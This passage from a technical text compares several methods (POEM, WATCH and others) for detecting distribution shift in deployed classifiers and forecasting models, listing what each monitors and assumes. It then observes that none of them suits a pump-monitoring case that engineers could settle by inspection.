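|---|---|---|
| POEM | Entropy of the adapting classifier | None; it adapts to any change it detects |
| Schirmer and colleagues | Estimated error of the adapting classifier | 1,000 labelled samples from before deployment, and an assumption about confidence |
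| WATCH | Errors and inputs of a fixed model | True outcomes, and an assumption that reweighting can account for harmless changes |
| Han and colleagues | Errors of the frozen forecasting model | True values that arrive later, which do not reveal the cause |
| Niloy and colleagues | Batch statistics from an unadapted copy | None; every sudden change causes a reset |

WATCH comes closest to what the pump needs, but a recalibrated gauge or a thicker fluid would also change the relation between flow and pressure in a healthy pump. Engineers could settle such cases, and learn whether it is safe to record a new reference, by inspecting the pump, but none of these methods includes an inspection.
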